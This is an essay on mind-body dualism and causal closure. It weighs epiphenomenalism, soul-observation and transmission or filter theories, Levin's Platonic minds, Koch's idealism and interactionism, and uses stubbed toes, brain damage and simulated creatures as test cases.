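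People who touch a hot stove sometimes pull their hand away before they feel any pain, so the withdrawal does not require pain. The epiphenomenalist can suggest that slower reactions work the same way without our noticing. Robinson accepts that this does not show that pain never causes a withdrawal. He also cites Benjamin Libet, who asked people to move whenever they felt the urge and to report when they felt it. Libet found a brain signal about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. Other researchers found that people sometimes think they partly control movements they do not control at all. These results make it easier to believe that the feeling of causing an action is mistaken. But the experiments were not designed to show that consciousness has no effects, and Libet himself thought that a person might still veto the movement after feeling the urge.

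Chalmers points out more generally that we observe only that certain experiences come before certain actions. If epiphenomenalism were true, we would observe the same thing and be just as inclined to believe that the experiences caused the actions, so the observation neither counts against the view nor supports it. We trust the common-cause account of barometers because someone can push the needle down by hand and see that no storm follows, but nobody can run the comparable test on pain by removing it while leaving the brain exactly as it was. The common-cause reply therefore shows only that epiphenomenalism fits what we observe, and the positive reason for believing it has to come from closure.

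Some critics add that epiphenomenalists apply a double standard, since they trust the intuition that experience is not physical but ignore the intuition that pain has effects. Chalmers replies that each of us is aware of having experiences that need explaining, but not of those experiences having effects, so a theory that denies only the effects contradicts nothing we are aware of. Physicalists who think nothing is left to explain once they have described what the brain does will not accept his first claim.

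### Other people's minds

We usually judge what other people feel from their behaviour, verbal reports and facial expressions (Mørch 2023, *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*). If a friend's groan is evidence of pain because pain caused the groan, an epiphenomenalist seems to have no evidence that anyone else feels anything.

Robinson replies by reasoning from similar causes to similar effects. Other people's bodies are built very much like yours, so if a pin hurts you, it probably hurts them. He argues that this is, if anything, safer than reasoning from similar effects to similar causes, because quite different causes can produce very similar effects, as when one person groans in pain and another groans because they are acting.

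Jackson replies that behaviour can still be evidence of experiences such as pain. If you read in *The Times* that Spurs have won, you have good reason to think that *The Telegraph* also reports the win, although neither newspaper copies the other. You can reason from the first report back to the match, and from the match to the second report. Likewise, you can reason from a groan back to a brain event, and from the brain event to a pain. Jackson concedes that this reasoning is less secure than in the newspaper case, but he thinks that interactionists have the same problem.

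He is right that any dualist has to generalise from one case, since you can check the link between brain states and feelings only in yourself. The replies work less well for creatures unlike us. An octopus's nervous system is very different from a human one, so Robinson's argument from similar construction gives little guidance about its pains. Jackson's argument requires knowing which features of a brain event matter for pain, and we cannot learn that from the groan alone. Both replies also assume that an epiphenomenalist can know his own pains, which many critics deny.

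Jackson also responded to the complaint that qualia which do nothing and explain nothing are an "excrescence" on the scientific picture. He agreed that we cannot understand how they fit in, but said we should expect this, because evolution equipped us to understand what mattered for survival, and qualia without effects would not have mattered. He imagined intelligent sea slugs on the ocean floor whose science works well for their surroundings. Some of their philosophers wrongly believe that this science could in principle describe everything. Beings far more intelligent than us might see us in the same way. The story makes it plausible that some facts are beyond our grasp, but it gives no reason to think that facts about qualia are among them.

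### Souls that watch

Epiphenomenalism is compatible with both property dualism and substance dualism. The more common form is property dualist, and Chalmers places Jackson, Robinson and himself in that group. The rarer form adds a separate soul that the brain acts on. Huxley described this form without endorsing it. If animals have souls, he wrote, the soul is like the bell of a clock, and consciousness is like the sound the bell makes when the works strike it.

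He also quoted a passage from Charles Bonnet, an eighteenth-century Genevan naturalist who had developed the idea further. Bonnet imagined an automaton that does everything a person does. Its senses pass motion to its brain, which stores the motions and moves the muscles. Words are motions too, so combinations of them can take the place of judgment and reasoning. Bonnet wrote that giving this automaton a soul that watches its movements and believes itself to be their author would make it a man. He saw that his hypothesis removed the puzzle of how a soul acts on a body but not the puzzle of how a body acts on a soul.

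Alexander Pruss proposes a way round Bonnet's remaining puzzle in *Forwards causal closure and dualist theories of perception* (2021). On the usual dualist account of perception, the brain processes sensory data and then produces an experience. Pruss thinks a physical brain cannot do this because of forward closure, the principle that physical causes have only physical effects. He argues that a thing with the power to produce something "spooky" would itself be spooky. If brains produced non-physical pains, brains would not be physical, which he finds absurd. That would also undermine property dualism, which is meant to allow people to be physical things with some non-physical properties.

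The principle was not entirely new. Gabbani, in *The Causal Closure of What?*, quotes a 1996 formulation in which Kim says that neither the causes nor the effects of a physical event ever take you outside the physical domain. Forward closure is also half of the two-way principle that Montero thinks is hard to support. She compares non-physical effects that do nothing in return to invisible fairies with no causal powers. No experiment could rule them out, so Pruss has to rely on the concept of the physical, and he calls forward closure a plausible candidate for a conceptual truth. Montero defines a thing as physical if it is not mental at the most basic level, and on that definition forward closure is not a conceptual truth. A brain made of non-mental parts could be physical in her sense and still produce pains under a basic law. Pruss might answer that this power already makes the brain partly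 mental, but then he and Montero mean different things by "physical".

His alternative account of a hurt toe has three steps:

1. The injury affects the nerves, which carry data to the brain.
2. The brain processes the data.
3. The soul "observes" the processed data, and the person feels pain.

Only the first two steps are causal. Observation is a basic relation between a soul and whatever is in the brain, and it holds even when there are no data there, in which case the soul has a perceptual blank. The data do not cause the observing or change the soul in itself. If your sister has a child, you become an aunt or uncle, although the change took place in her. Pruss holds that a soul comes to feel a pain in a similar way, because something has changed in the brain it was already observing. On this account the brain produces nothing non-physical, so forward closure holds. The theory has to assume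 substance dualism, since nothing physical could stand in this relation to a brain.

Pruss's argument is weakest in its claim that the soul itself does not change. A man can become an uncle without any change in himself, but it is hard to think of a toothache as a change that happens outside the person who feels it. The argument also depends on a narrow idea of causation. If a cause is anything that makes a difference to what happens next, then the brain data cause the pain, since the person would feel nothing without them, and forward closure is false.

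Pruss allows that the soul may do more than observe. He suggests that its observing might trigger the collapse of a quantum state in the brain, the change in which a range of possible outcomes becomes a single one, and that it might cause a person to say "You stepped on my foot." He accepts that ordinary closure would then fail, because a physical thing does not become spooky by having a spooky cause. But if the soul speaks because it observes the data, the data seem to have caused the words through the soul, so something physical has acted on something non-physical after all. Pruss answers that the soul has a conditional power to produce those words if it observes a certain kind of brain state. When the condition holds and the soul uses the power, the cause is the soul and not the condition. The foot-stepping explains the words without causing them in the strict sense. He compares this to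 answered prayer, in which he thinks a prayer explains what God does but cannot cause God to do it.

The full theory is therefore not a receiving-only model. In the strict sense of "cause", the soul causes changes in the brain, but the brain causes none in the soul. In the looser sense, in which stepping on someone's foot causes them to complain, causation runs both ways.

### What the soul would have to do

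Suppose a soul can reason and receive from the brain but cannot act on it. A woman in a restaurant looks at the bill. Her brain adds it up to 42 and her soul, correctly, to 45. She says "42" and puts down 42, because her brain controls her tongue and hands. The soul's answer can never affect her speech or actions, so nobody else could find out that it was different. The same would be true of its decisions. If the soul always agreed with the brain, there would have to be a reason. Either the brain determines what the soul thinks, so that the soul's reasoning only repeats the brain's, or something like Leibniz's pre-established harmony keeps the two in agreement.

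If the brain does all the reasoning, as Bonnet supposed, then the soul only observes the reasoning and mistakes itself for the reasoner. Dualists who accept this can no longer argue that human speech is too intelligent for a body alone to produce, because on their view the body produces it.

A separate mind that only receives from the brain might still explain why one person's sights, sounds and thoughts belong to a single point of view. Mørch describes this idea, that one subject has all the experiences, and an alternative, that the experiences join together directly without any further thing that has them. A property dualist can accept the alternative, which doesn't require a soul.

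The other attraction of a soul is that it might outlive the body. But if the brain does all the thinking and remembering, a soul without a brain would be like Huxley's bell without the clock, and on Pruss's account it would presumably have only the perceptual blank. A soul that could think for itself would have something left after death, but if it only received from the brain, it could not have told anyone its thoughts during life. Pruss's soul can, because he gives up causal closure and lets it act on the brain.

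## Minds that only project onto the brain

A soul that only watches the brain would keep little after the brain dies. People who hope for more have often reversed the relationship. On their view, which philosophers call the transmission theory, consciousness exists first, outside the physical world, and the brain lets some of it through. The theory seems to suit a mind that acts on the brain without the brain acting on it, although its best-known defender did not hold it in that form.

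### James's prism

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, used the theory to answer an objection to life after death, that thought is a function of the brain and so must stop when the brain decays. In *Human Immortality* (1898), he accepted for the sake of argument that thought is a function of the brain, but pointed out that "function" can mean several things. A kettle produces steam. A crossbow's trigger releases the string, and the bow springs back into shape by itself. A prism transmits light from elsewhere, bending it and sorting it by colour. An organ's keys also transmit, opening the pipes to let out wind already waiting in the air-chest. Physiologists assume that the brain produces thought as a kettle produces steam. James replied that everything they had found would also be true if the brain worked like a prism. Smashing a prism ends the coloured beam but not the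 light that entered it, and the source of thought could likewise survive the brain's decay.

James could also explain why consciousness comes and goes. Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, held that we are aware of something only when the bodily activity behind consciousness passes a threshold, which rises in drowsiness and falls in states of great lucidity. James took the threshold to be an obstruction in the brain. When the brain is fully active, the obstruction is low and a great deal of consciousness gets through, while in heavy sleep only an occasional wave does. Signals from the senses also lower it. James told his audience that as they heard his voice, their brains became "more pervious" and an awareness of what he was saying slipped in from behind the veil.

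James knew that this sounded like a mere metaphor, but he answered that nobody understands any better how the brain could produce consciousness. Scientists observe only that consciousness changes when brain activity changes. We can see roughly how a kettle makes steam, since water and steam are both molecules in motion, but nobody can say how molecules in motion would make a feeling. James thought the two theories were "exactly on a par" for the purposes of debate.

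He was right that the correlation alone does not show which theory is true, and there is still no agreed explanation of how a brain could produce a feeling. But the transmission theory also has an unexplained process, and it adds an unobserved source. We know that prisms transmit light because we can take the prism away and look at the beam that was falling on it, whereas nobody has observed a source of consciousness beyond the brain. James thought it an advantage that consciousness need not start afresh in every new brain. Yet some law would still have to fix what each state of each brain lets through, and that law would be just as complicated as the one the production theory needs.

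The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, whom James quotes at length in his notes, went further and claimed that no evidence for materialism could count against a theory of this kind. On Schiller's view, if a man loses consciousness when his brain is injured, the injury may have destroyed only the mechanism through which his consciousness was expressed. If he later recovers a lost ability because other parts of the brain take over, his consciousness is now expressed through a substitute mechanism. Schiller considered this a strength, but if the theory fits whatever happens to a patient, no patient's case gives us a reason to believe it.

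### What the medium would have to say

James did not say clearly whether the consciousness that comes through a brain then changes anything in that brain, and the answer matters a great deal.

Suppose the source of consciousness changes nothing in the brain. This fits James's remark that the brain would be the "independent variable" and that the mind would vary with it. When you stub your toe, a brain state lets a pain through, and you say "that hurts" because of nerve activity that would have happened anyway. This view preserves causal closure, but it is epiphenomenalism again. The only change is that the brain lets pains through, whereas Huxley thought it produced them. The source would make no difference to what anyone says or does in life, though it would matter a good deal to what happens after death.

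James also counted it in his theory's favour that it made sense of premonitions, apparitions and mediums, and he believed that some of these reports were true. He said a medium may know things about a sitter's private affairs that she could hardly have learned by sight, hearing or inference. It is hard to see where such knowledge comes from on the production theory, whereas James's theory holds that it already exists beyond the physical world and gets through when the brain's threshold is unusually low.

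Suppose a medium correctly tells a visitor that his brother owes him forty dollars. If the physical history of her brain would have made her say this anyway, she was right by luck. If she said it because of information from outside the physical world, that information must have affected the movements of her tongue. The earlier physical state of her brain and surroundings was then not enough to produce the words, and closure is false. So the evidence that James thought counted most directly against the production theory works only if the mind acts on the brain. The evidence is also weak. James refers his readers to articles by the psychical researcher Frederic Myers and describes no case in any detail, and a sceptic will suspect that the visitor let something slip.

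In James's theory, the brain also affects the larger consciousness. Critics had objected that if each mind is part of one larger consciousness, a dead person's mind will merge back into it and no individual will survive. In a preface to the second edition, James replied that there could be any number of separate minds behind the material world. Your present consciousness might be an extract from a larger self of your own, and the brain, in transmitting it, would leave traces on the rest of that self, as a cheque-book keeps a stub for every cheque. Those traces could be your memories of having lived. This is causation from brain to mind, and James needed it because without the traces the surviving self would not know whose life had ended. Since the medium's words require causation from mind to brain, his full theory is a form of interactionism.

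### A mind with no news of the toe

In a projection-only model, the mind acts on the brain but receives nothing from it. When a toe hits a table, the signal travels up the leg to the brain and stops there. The mind keeps sending thoughts and decisions, but it does not know that the toe has hit anything, or that there is a table. It might send a decision to keep walking. It might also send a pain, but it would have no reason to send it when the toe is hurt rather than at any other time.

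A dualist could try to fix this by saying that pains are physical events in the brain and that only thought and will come from outside. But the present case for dualism rests mostly on experiences such as pain, which this version concedes are physical. It also fails to solve the problem, because the decision to sit down and rub the toe should depend at least partly on the pain.

What we feel depends on signals that reach the brain, so the mind cannot be bypassing the brain and perceiving the body directly. When a dentist injects anesthetic near a nerve in the jaw, the pain stops while the drilling continues. A mind that perceived the tooth directly would feel the same pain with or without the injection.

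Alexander Pruss's soul, which observes the brain and can make a person speak, comes closest to a workable version. It can learn of an injured toe by observing the brain. But it counts as projection-only just in Pruss's strict sense of "cause", since in the ordinary sense the brain and the soul affect each other. The remaining option is for God to arrange in advance that pains and injuries coincide, but then the mind need not act on the brain either, because God could arrange for the person's words to match its thoughts in the same way.

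This probably explains why surveys of dualism leave out the projection-only model. Any version that gives the mind some knowledge of its own body reintroduces influence from the brain on the mind, even if under another name.

### The damaged radio

Present-day defenders of transmission tend to replace the prism with a radio or a television. Gomez-Marin and Arnau, in *The False Problem of Consciousness*, remark that you can make a television's picture appear and disappear by interfering with its circuits, yet nobody concludes that the actors were in the living room. They also revive a comparison by the French philosopher Henri Bergson. If you pull out the nail a coat hangs on, the coat falls, but you cannot work out the shape of the coat from the shape of the nail. In their view, brain injuries show that brain and consciousness depend on each other, not that they are the same thing. On Bergson's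 account, an injury harms the place where the mind is inserted into the body but leaves the mind more or less as it was.

The receiver analogy is a fair argument against inferring that the mind is identical with the brain from the fact that it depends on the brain. It explains brain damage less well, because damage does much more than switch consciousness on and off. A flat battery silences a radio and a torn speaker makes the newsreader's voice buzz, but no fault in the radio makes her clearly announce a different election result. If the brain is a receiver, injuries should muffle the mind or cut it off without changing what it thinks and wants.

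Some cases look like a fault in the connection between mind and body. People with damage to Broca's area, a region usually in the left half of the brain, can lose the ability to speak while still understanding what others say. *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity* (Schleisman and Levin, 2026) uses locked-in syndrome to show how little behaviour can reveal. People with this syndrome are almost completely paralysed but can think more or less normally. Some of them communicate by moving their eyes, and they know that something is wrong with the connection.

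In Wernicke's aphasia, by contrast, which follows damage further back in the brain, people often speak fluently but make little sense. They have trouble understanding speech and may not notice that anything has changed. If the mind were an undamaged transmitter, it should notice. A defender can reply that the line back to the mind is broken too, so the mind cannot hear what its own mouth is saying. But the mind should then notice that the line has failed, as a radio presenter notices when their headphones fail.

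Changes of character are even harder to explain if the brain only transmits the mind. James mentions the anatomist Paul Flechsig, who attributed the callousness of certain criminals to degeneration in a part of the brain that he thought supplied the feeling of one's own body. James cited him only as an illustration and did not vouch for the anatomy. A better-established example is one form of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys tissue at the front and sides of the brain. A considerate person with this form may become indifferent to their family's feelings and see nothing odd about it, even while their speech remains clear.

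The transmission theorist's best answer is to compare the brain to coloured glass again, instead of a radio. Glass changes light by holding some of it back. White light without its blue looks yellow, and a person whose damaged brain held back sympathy might look callous. This works, at least for changes that we can describe as losses. But it also means that whether somebody is kind or callous depends on their brain, since the light reaching the glass is the same throughout. James recognised this. He said that what we all want to keep after death is the limitations and peculiarities that make us who we are, and on his theory the brain supplies those. He suggested that losing some of them might not be so regrettable, and left the subject to future lecturers.

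If the brain receives the mind as a radio receives a broadcast, the mind should carry on under general anaesthesia, just as a broadcast carries on when you turn off the set. Yet people who wake from a general anaesthetic usually have nothing to report. Masi, in *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (2023), the fullest recent defence of the filter idea from neuroscience, objects that having no memory of an experience is not the same as having had none. Under twilight anaesthesia, patients answer questions and carry out small tasks during an operation and remember none of it afterwards. This is a good reason not to treat a blank memory as proof of unconsciousness, but it does little to help the radio analogy. A presenter who talks through a listener's power cut can say afterwards what she said, and once the anaesthetic wears off, the connection between mind and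 brain is working again. If the mind still cannot say what it was doing during the operation, then either it was doing nothing or the record of what it did depended on the brain. Schiller would reply that the brain's job is to make us forget, but this again fits any result.

In split-brain surgery, surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Masi thinks the results count against the view that the brain makes consciousness by integrating information. If it did, cutting the bundle should divide the person or at least dim their consciousness, yet patients say they are the same person as before, and their relatives agree. He admits that researchers dispute how unified these patients are, and that some connections deeper in the brain survive the operation.

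But he also describes some patients who, after the operation, reach with one hand for a piece of clothing they do not want while struggling to put on something else. This should not happen if both halves of the brain are receiving from the same mind. If one mind is sending instructions to both hands, it is contradicting itself without knowing it. If the stray hand is acting on its own, half a brain can choose a garment and guide a hand to it without an outside mind, and we have to ask which of the patient's ordinary actions need one.

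### What is left for the source

Masi bases his case on several findings that he thinks are hard to reconcile with the idea that mind and brain are the same. Surgeons have removed half of the brain from patients with epilepsy, and most of these patients think about as well as before, although they are somewhat worse at recognising words and faces. A woman who grew up without a left temporal lobe, where much of our language processing normally happens, speaks both English and Russian. Four children with almost no cerebral cortex, whom doctors had certified as vegetative, came to recognise people and to show preferences in music.

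Some adults have skulls largely full of fluid. The most famous is a 44-year-old man in Marseille who had an IQ of 75, a job and a family. Accounts differ on how much brain he had. Masi puts its size at 50 to 75 percent of the normal volume, while Schleisman and Levin, apparently writing about the same man, say he had roughly 5 percent of a brain. Masi attributes the 5 percent figure to different patients, whom the paediatrician John Lorber reported in 1980. Slow pressure from fluid can also squeeze brain tissue into a thin layer without killing most of its cells, so a scan that looks nearly empty does not show how many neurons are left.

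All of these people had enough brain tissue to do what they did. Their cases show that mental abilities are less tied to particular places in the brain than textbooks used to suggest, which counts against a theory that puts consciousness in one spot. They provide little evidence about whether the remaining tissue produces the mind or lets it through, because on either theory that tissue has taken over the work of the missing part.

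In reported cases of terminal lucidity, people with advanced dementia or other severe brain damage suddenly recognise their relatives and talk clearly again, sometimes shortly before they die. These episodes may last only a few minutes, and Masi points out that the brain could hardly rewire itself in that time. On the filter theory, the mind was intact all along and got through when the barrier briefly gave way. But the barrier had been breaking down for years in these patients, and during that time less of the mind came through. The theorist has to say that damage to the filter usually blocks the mind but unblocks it near the end. A lucid patient also has to find names, form sentences and move the tongue, so the circuits for doing this must have worked during the episode. Nobody knows what restarts them, and physicalists still need to explain it, but the cases suggest that the disease had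 disabled parts of the brain without destroying them.

Masi's other main evidence comes from psychedelic drugs. A 2012 brain-imaging study found that they reduced brain activity, and that the largest reductions accompanied the most intense experiences. This fits the novelist Aldous Huxley's idea that the brain is a "reducing valve" that protects us from being overwhelmed by a universal mind. Deep anaesthesia also reduces brain activity, though, and does not usually cause visions. If reduced activity can accompany either expanded experience or none at all, the amount of activity is the wrong thing to measure. A physicalist can suppose that the drugs quieten regions that normally restrain other regions.

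Masi concedes that each finding could be fitted into physicalism by itself. He claims only that together they support "equally well" a view on which mind comes first. He also allows that the brain may store some kinds of memory and carry out simpler kinds of cognition, such as processing sights and sounds, while something else handles abstract thought, planning and decision. But these higher abilities survive no better than the others when the brain is impaired. Dementia damages planning and judgement along with everything else, and a few glasses of wine interfere with anyone's reasoning. Elisabeth made much the same point to Descartes about the vapours.

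The more effects of brain damage we attribute to the filter, the less the source contributes. If the brain determines which words a person finds, what they remember, whether they are kind and how well they reason, the source supplies only the fact that all this feels like something. A dualist may be content with that, since physics seems to leave it out. But what comes through then has no content of its own that could influence what the person says, so consciousness again depends on the brain and does nothing to it.

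### Levin's patterns

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, has proposed a newer kind of mind from outside the physical world, and he thinks it does affect that world. In a 2025 preprint, *Ingressing Minds*, he suggests that mathematical facts belong to an ordered, non-physical "Platonic space", which also contains more active patterns, including kinds of minds. In his account, evolution and engineers build bodies that act as pointers into this space, and through them particular patterns "ingress", or enter, the physical world.

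Levin argues in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* that non-physical facts already make a difference to physical things. If you keep asking why things in physics or biology are as they are, he says, you end up with mathematical facts that no change in physics could alter. One of his examples is Feigenbaum's constant, a number of about 4.67 that turns up in many unrelated systems as they pass from regular to chaotic behaviour. He concludes that the interaction problem is no worse for minds than it has been for mathematics since Pythagoras. On his view, we are patterns in the Platonic space rather than bodies that have minds, and consciousness is the view from that space into the physical world.

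Levin's laboratory evidence includes xenobots, small living constructs that his group made from frog cells. They move and behave coherently, although no evolutionary history prepared cells to live in that form. Since neither genes nor past selection seems to account for these abilities, he looks for a further source. *Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, replies that physical constraint explains all his cases, and that the same mathematics turns up in different materials because they are under similar constraints. This seems the simpler account, since snowflakes also have six arms without any process of selection, and nobody thinks they need an input from elsewhere. Levin intends to measure how much form and function a system delivers beyond the effort that went into making it. A surplus would show that biologists had missed something, but it might be something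 about cells rather than an input from elsewhere.

Levin realises that anyone who thinks causes work like colliding billiard balls will assume that non-physical patterns cause nothing, and he offers two other definitions of causation. On the first, A causes B if A is the most insightful explanation of why we got B and not C. On the second, which he takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, A causes B if changing A would have made B different. He thinks Platonic patterns meet both definitions.

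A gardener with 23 pots tries for an hour to arrange them in a rectangle with more than one row, and fails. The most insightful explanation is that 23 is a prime number, so by Levin's definition of causes in terms of insight, the primeness of 23 caused her to fail. But her hands moved the pots, her nerves moved her hands, and there is a complete physical explanation of how each pot ended up where it is. A truth that holds whatever happens can explain why every attempt fails without adding anything to these physical explanations, so it doesn't violate causal closure. Levin can keep his non-physical causes on this definition, but only because they do not intervene in physical events, which is what physicalists say a non-physical mind cannot do.

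The definition in terms of tweaking is stricter, and mathematical truths do not seem to meet it. If we ask what would have happened with 24 pots, we are only changing the number of pots. To tweak the mathematics, we would have to suppose that 23 was not prime, and it is not clear what that would mean. Some philosophers do try to reason from impossible suppositions like this, but Pearl's method involves setting a variable to a different value, and whether 23 is prime has only one possible value. We can change which pattern enters a body by building a different body, but that is a physical change, which may be enough to explain the new behaviour.

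Minds are supposed to vary. You might have decided to stay at home today, and then your legs would have moved differently. If Levin's patterns can also vary, we can ask whether a different pattern would have led to different behaviour, with every earlier physical fact the same. If it would, causal closure is false, and Levin needs evidence of physical events in brains or xenobots that physics does not account for. If it would not, the pattern makes no difference that the body does not already make. The comparison with mathematics cannot decide this, because it works only for patterns that could not have been different.

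The stubbed toe raises the same difficulty in the other direction, from body to mind. Nothing that happens to a body can change the fact that 23 is prime. If minds were like that, no injury could affect them, and Levin would have a projection-only model. But he calls consciousness a view into the physical world, and a view takes something in. A pattern that takes in what happens to a toe and responds is in two-way contact with a body, like Descartes's soul, and Pythagoras offers no precedent for it.

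His other example is the algorithm, a non-physical thing that in his view controls how electrons flow in a computer. He jokes that anyone who thinks algorithms are epiphenomenal will never get a job at a software company. But a programmer fixes a bug by changing the electrical charges stored in a machine, and those charges direct the current. The dispute is over whether the algorithm, considered as something that would exist without any machines, does anything further. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, argues that this idea faces a special difficulty in explaining how an abstract formal structure could have causal powers at all.

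Other writers have made the same complaint about Levin. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that his Platonism "resurrects" the interaction problem. Closer To Truth's *Levin’s Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* is a sympathetic summary that quotes him calling his view "quite dualistic". It lists as an open question how he answers the traditional view that abstract objects cause nothing.

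Friendlier readers have suggested repairs. The newsletter footnotes2plato, in *A Dialogue with Michael Levin*, draws on Alfred North Whitehead, for whom forms are pure possibilities and actual events select among them. The events then do the selecting, and so presumably the causing. Turkis, in *Space for a Post Critical Platonism*, would add a "paradigmatic" cause to Aristotle's list, in which a Form causes things by being the model for them. This avoids competition with physical causes, but a sculptor's model doesn't make the sculpture, so the proposal leaves open whether the mind ever acts on the brain.

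Schleisman and Levin conclude that engineers who want a conscious machine might have to "lasso" consciousness where it already exists and give it artificial intelligence to use, instead of adding complexity and expecting consciousness to emerge.

### Koch and the idealist's filter

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, of the Allen Institute in Seattle, recently became a prominent supporter of the filter view. He spent much of his career looking for the brain activity that goes with conscious experience, and in a 2004 book quoted by Gomez-Marin and Arnau, his working hypothesis was that consciousness emerges from features of neurons. He had bet David Chalmers that science would find the mechanism within 25 years, and he conceded the bet in 2023. ScienceAlert (2026) reports that he presented his challenges to the usual understanding of consciousness at a symposium in Porto in April 2026. He told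 the magazine that it may be time to rethink the assumption that brains produce consciousness. He now takes seriously a view called analytic idealism, which holds that consciousness is a basic feature of reality and that the brain filters or shapes it.

Koch says that an experience on a beach some years ago, in which the boundary between himself and the world dissolved, changed how he saw reality. He does not offer it as scientific evidence, and he describes idealism as a metaphysical framework that someone still has to turn into testable hypotheses. Neuroscience News reports that he also says terminal lucidity and near-death experiences are hard for materialists to explain. People can describe a near-death experience only after they have recovered, so it is difficult to establish what their brains were doing at the time.

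Koch's filter belongs to idealism rather than dualism. An idealist believes that only mind exists, and that what we call matter, including brains, is the way some of it appears to us. When a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and the patient sees a flash, the idealist takes both the probe and the flash to be fundamentally mental, so nothing has to cross from one kind of thing to another and Elisabeth's question does not come up. James's picture of the material world as a veil over something more real also leans toward idealism, but he explained in a note that he was arguing in dualist terms because the objection to immortality was put that way.

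The word "filter" is harder to understand if the brain is only an appearance within consciousness. A prism is separate from the light and stands in its path, but an appearance within consciousness cannot stand in front of consciousness and hold it back. Gomez-Marin and Arnau make a similar point against anyone who thinks both that the world consists of ideas and that the brain produces them. They argue that the brain would then be one item in the world of experience and would also have to produce all of it.

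An idealist also has to explain why one consciousness should divide into many people who cannot feel each other's pain, and why a world made of mind should follow laws as exact as those physicists have found. The question of causal closure then applies to appearances. We can still ask whether the events that appear to us as nerve cells firing follow from earlier appearances of the same kind, or whether they sometimes go differently because somebody is in pain.

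## Two-way interaction between separate substances, and the pairing problem

Interactionists think that nerve cells cause pain and that pain sometimes changes what nerve cells do, as seems to happen when someone stubs a toe. Most of them are willing to deny causal closure to keep both claims.

### The case for both arrows

If the soul of the woman who added up a restaurant bill only receives from her brain, it cannot tell anyone the correct total. If it only acts on her brain, it does not know that there is a bill. If each acts on the other, her soul can learn the figures from her brain, add them up and make her say the right total. "That hurts" also becomes a report in the ordinary sense, because the pain helped to cause the words.

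Koksvik (2006), in *In Defence of Interactionism*, argues that this gives interactionism a decisive advantage over epiphenomenalism for anyone who is already a dualist. Epiphenomenalism clashes with what nearly everyone believes about motivation, for instance that people take aspirin because their heads hurt. It also implies that your justification for judging that you are in pain does not depend on the pain. Koksvik does not argue for dualism itself, but asks whether interactionism survives the objections that apply only to it, because philosophers usually dismiss it on those grounds and then count its failure as support for physicalism.

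Koksvik accepts that closure contradicts interactionism, but argues that there is no credible evidence for closure and that the arguments for it rely on a premise a dualist has no reason to accept. Koksvik also thinks that some well-supported formulations of energy conservation leave room for a mind to act. On this view, physiologists could in principle show that interactionism is false. The physicalist David Lewis, whom Koksvik quotes, admired interactionism for "daring to face empirical refutation", although he expected it to be refuted.

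Koksvik mentions the wind, which must once have seemed a mysterious, unseen force that moved the leaves, and which turned out to be moving air. A dualist has to explain why the mind will not also turn out to be physical. The usual answer is that an account in terms of atoms would not be about pain, since it would leave out how pain feels. This answer suits an epiphenomenalist better than an interactionist, who holds that pain helps move the body, as wind moves leaves. Physical science is good at identifying what produces such effects. If physiologists could account for every movement of the tongue without mentioning a soul, the interactionist would still have the feeling to explain but would have lost the reason for saying that it has effects.

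The best-known modern defence of the view is *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), by the philosopher Karl Popper and the Nobel Prize-winning neurophysiologist John Eccles. Popper argued that theories, which are not physical objects, affect the physical world. For example, an engineer uses a theory of stresses to design a bridge, and steel ends up across a river partly because of that theory. A theory can have this effect only if somebody understands it, so Popper held that minds connect the two by grasping theories and moving hands. He concluded that the physical world is open to influence from outside. Physicalists agree that the engineer's understanding matters, but they think it is a brain state produced by lectures and textbooks. Popper's argument therefore needs a separate reason for thinking that understanding is not physical.

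Eccles supposed that a self-conscious mind scans activity in many areas of the cortex, selects and combines what interests it, and acts back on those areas. He thought this explained why we experience a single scene although the brain handles colour, shape and movement in different places. He later looked to quantum physics for the point at which the mind acts.

Richard Swinburne, in *Mind, Brain, and Free Will* (2013), argues that nobody could have good evidence that experiences lack physical effects. Experiments like Libet's depend on people reporting when they felt an urge to move, and Swinburne holds that a report is evidence of an urge only if the urge helped to cause it. A researcher who concluded that urges cause nothing would therefore undermine the data behind that conclusion. This reply is strong against Libet's experiments but weaker against a physiologist who traces the causes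 of a movement from cell to cell, because that work does not depend on anyone reporting a feeling.

*Recent Work on Mental Causation* notes that philosophers have begun to challenge the general presumption that interactionism is unworkable. McKay, a recent defender of interactionism, holds in *Problems with the “Problems” with Psychophysical Causation* that minds are immaterial substances whose effects on bodies are not redundant, and argues that the objections from closure, mystery and the pairing of souls with bodies all fail.

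Interactionism also explains the effects of brain damage better than the radio analogy does, because an injury can affect what the mind receives as well as what it sends. But to explain the changes of character in frontotemporal dementia, the interactionist has to accept that the brain can directly alter a person's concerns and judgement, which gives the soul a smaller role.

### Creatures whose minds run elsewhere

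Elisabeth doubted that interaction between a body and something outside the physical world made sense. *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True* (Chalmers, 1990) describes a world in which it would make sense.

Chalmers imagines programmers who build a simulated environment and put simulated beings in it. One set of rules governs the environment, and a separate program models the beings' thoughts and decisions. Over many generations the beings evolve until they are intelligent enough to do science. They discover regularities in their surroundings, call them the laws of physics, and suspect that the same laws govern their own behaviour. They are wrong, because their thinking takes place in a computer in another universe, which they cannot observe. If they looked inside their heads they would "just find an empty box", and Chalmers thinks they would have to conclude that they were non-material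 minds.

Suppose one of these creatures stubs its toe on a rock. The environment program detects the impact and sends data about it to the program that runs the creature's mind. The mind program sends back an instruction, and the creature lifts its foot and says "that hurts". Chalmers leaves this two-way exchange implicit, but the creatures need it to perceive their surroundings and act on their decisions. A physiologist in their world could trace one signal from the leg to the head and another from the head to the throat, but would find no mechanism connecting them. Causal closure is false in that world, and its inhabitants could discover this by experiment.

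The story shows that a mind outside a world's physics can receive from a body in that world and act on it without contradiction or mysterious machinery. A video game with a human player already works this way. Anyone who says that interaction from outside is inconceivable has to explain what is wrong with these cases.

It gives much less support to the idea that our own minds are like this. The environment and the creatures' minds both run on ordinary hardware, so the programmers would see one part of a computer affecting another. A physicalist can accept this and say that the creatures' minds are physical, although they are not part of the creatures' own physics. Descartes's soul was different, since he thought it had no size or parts in any universe.

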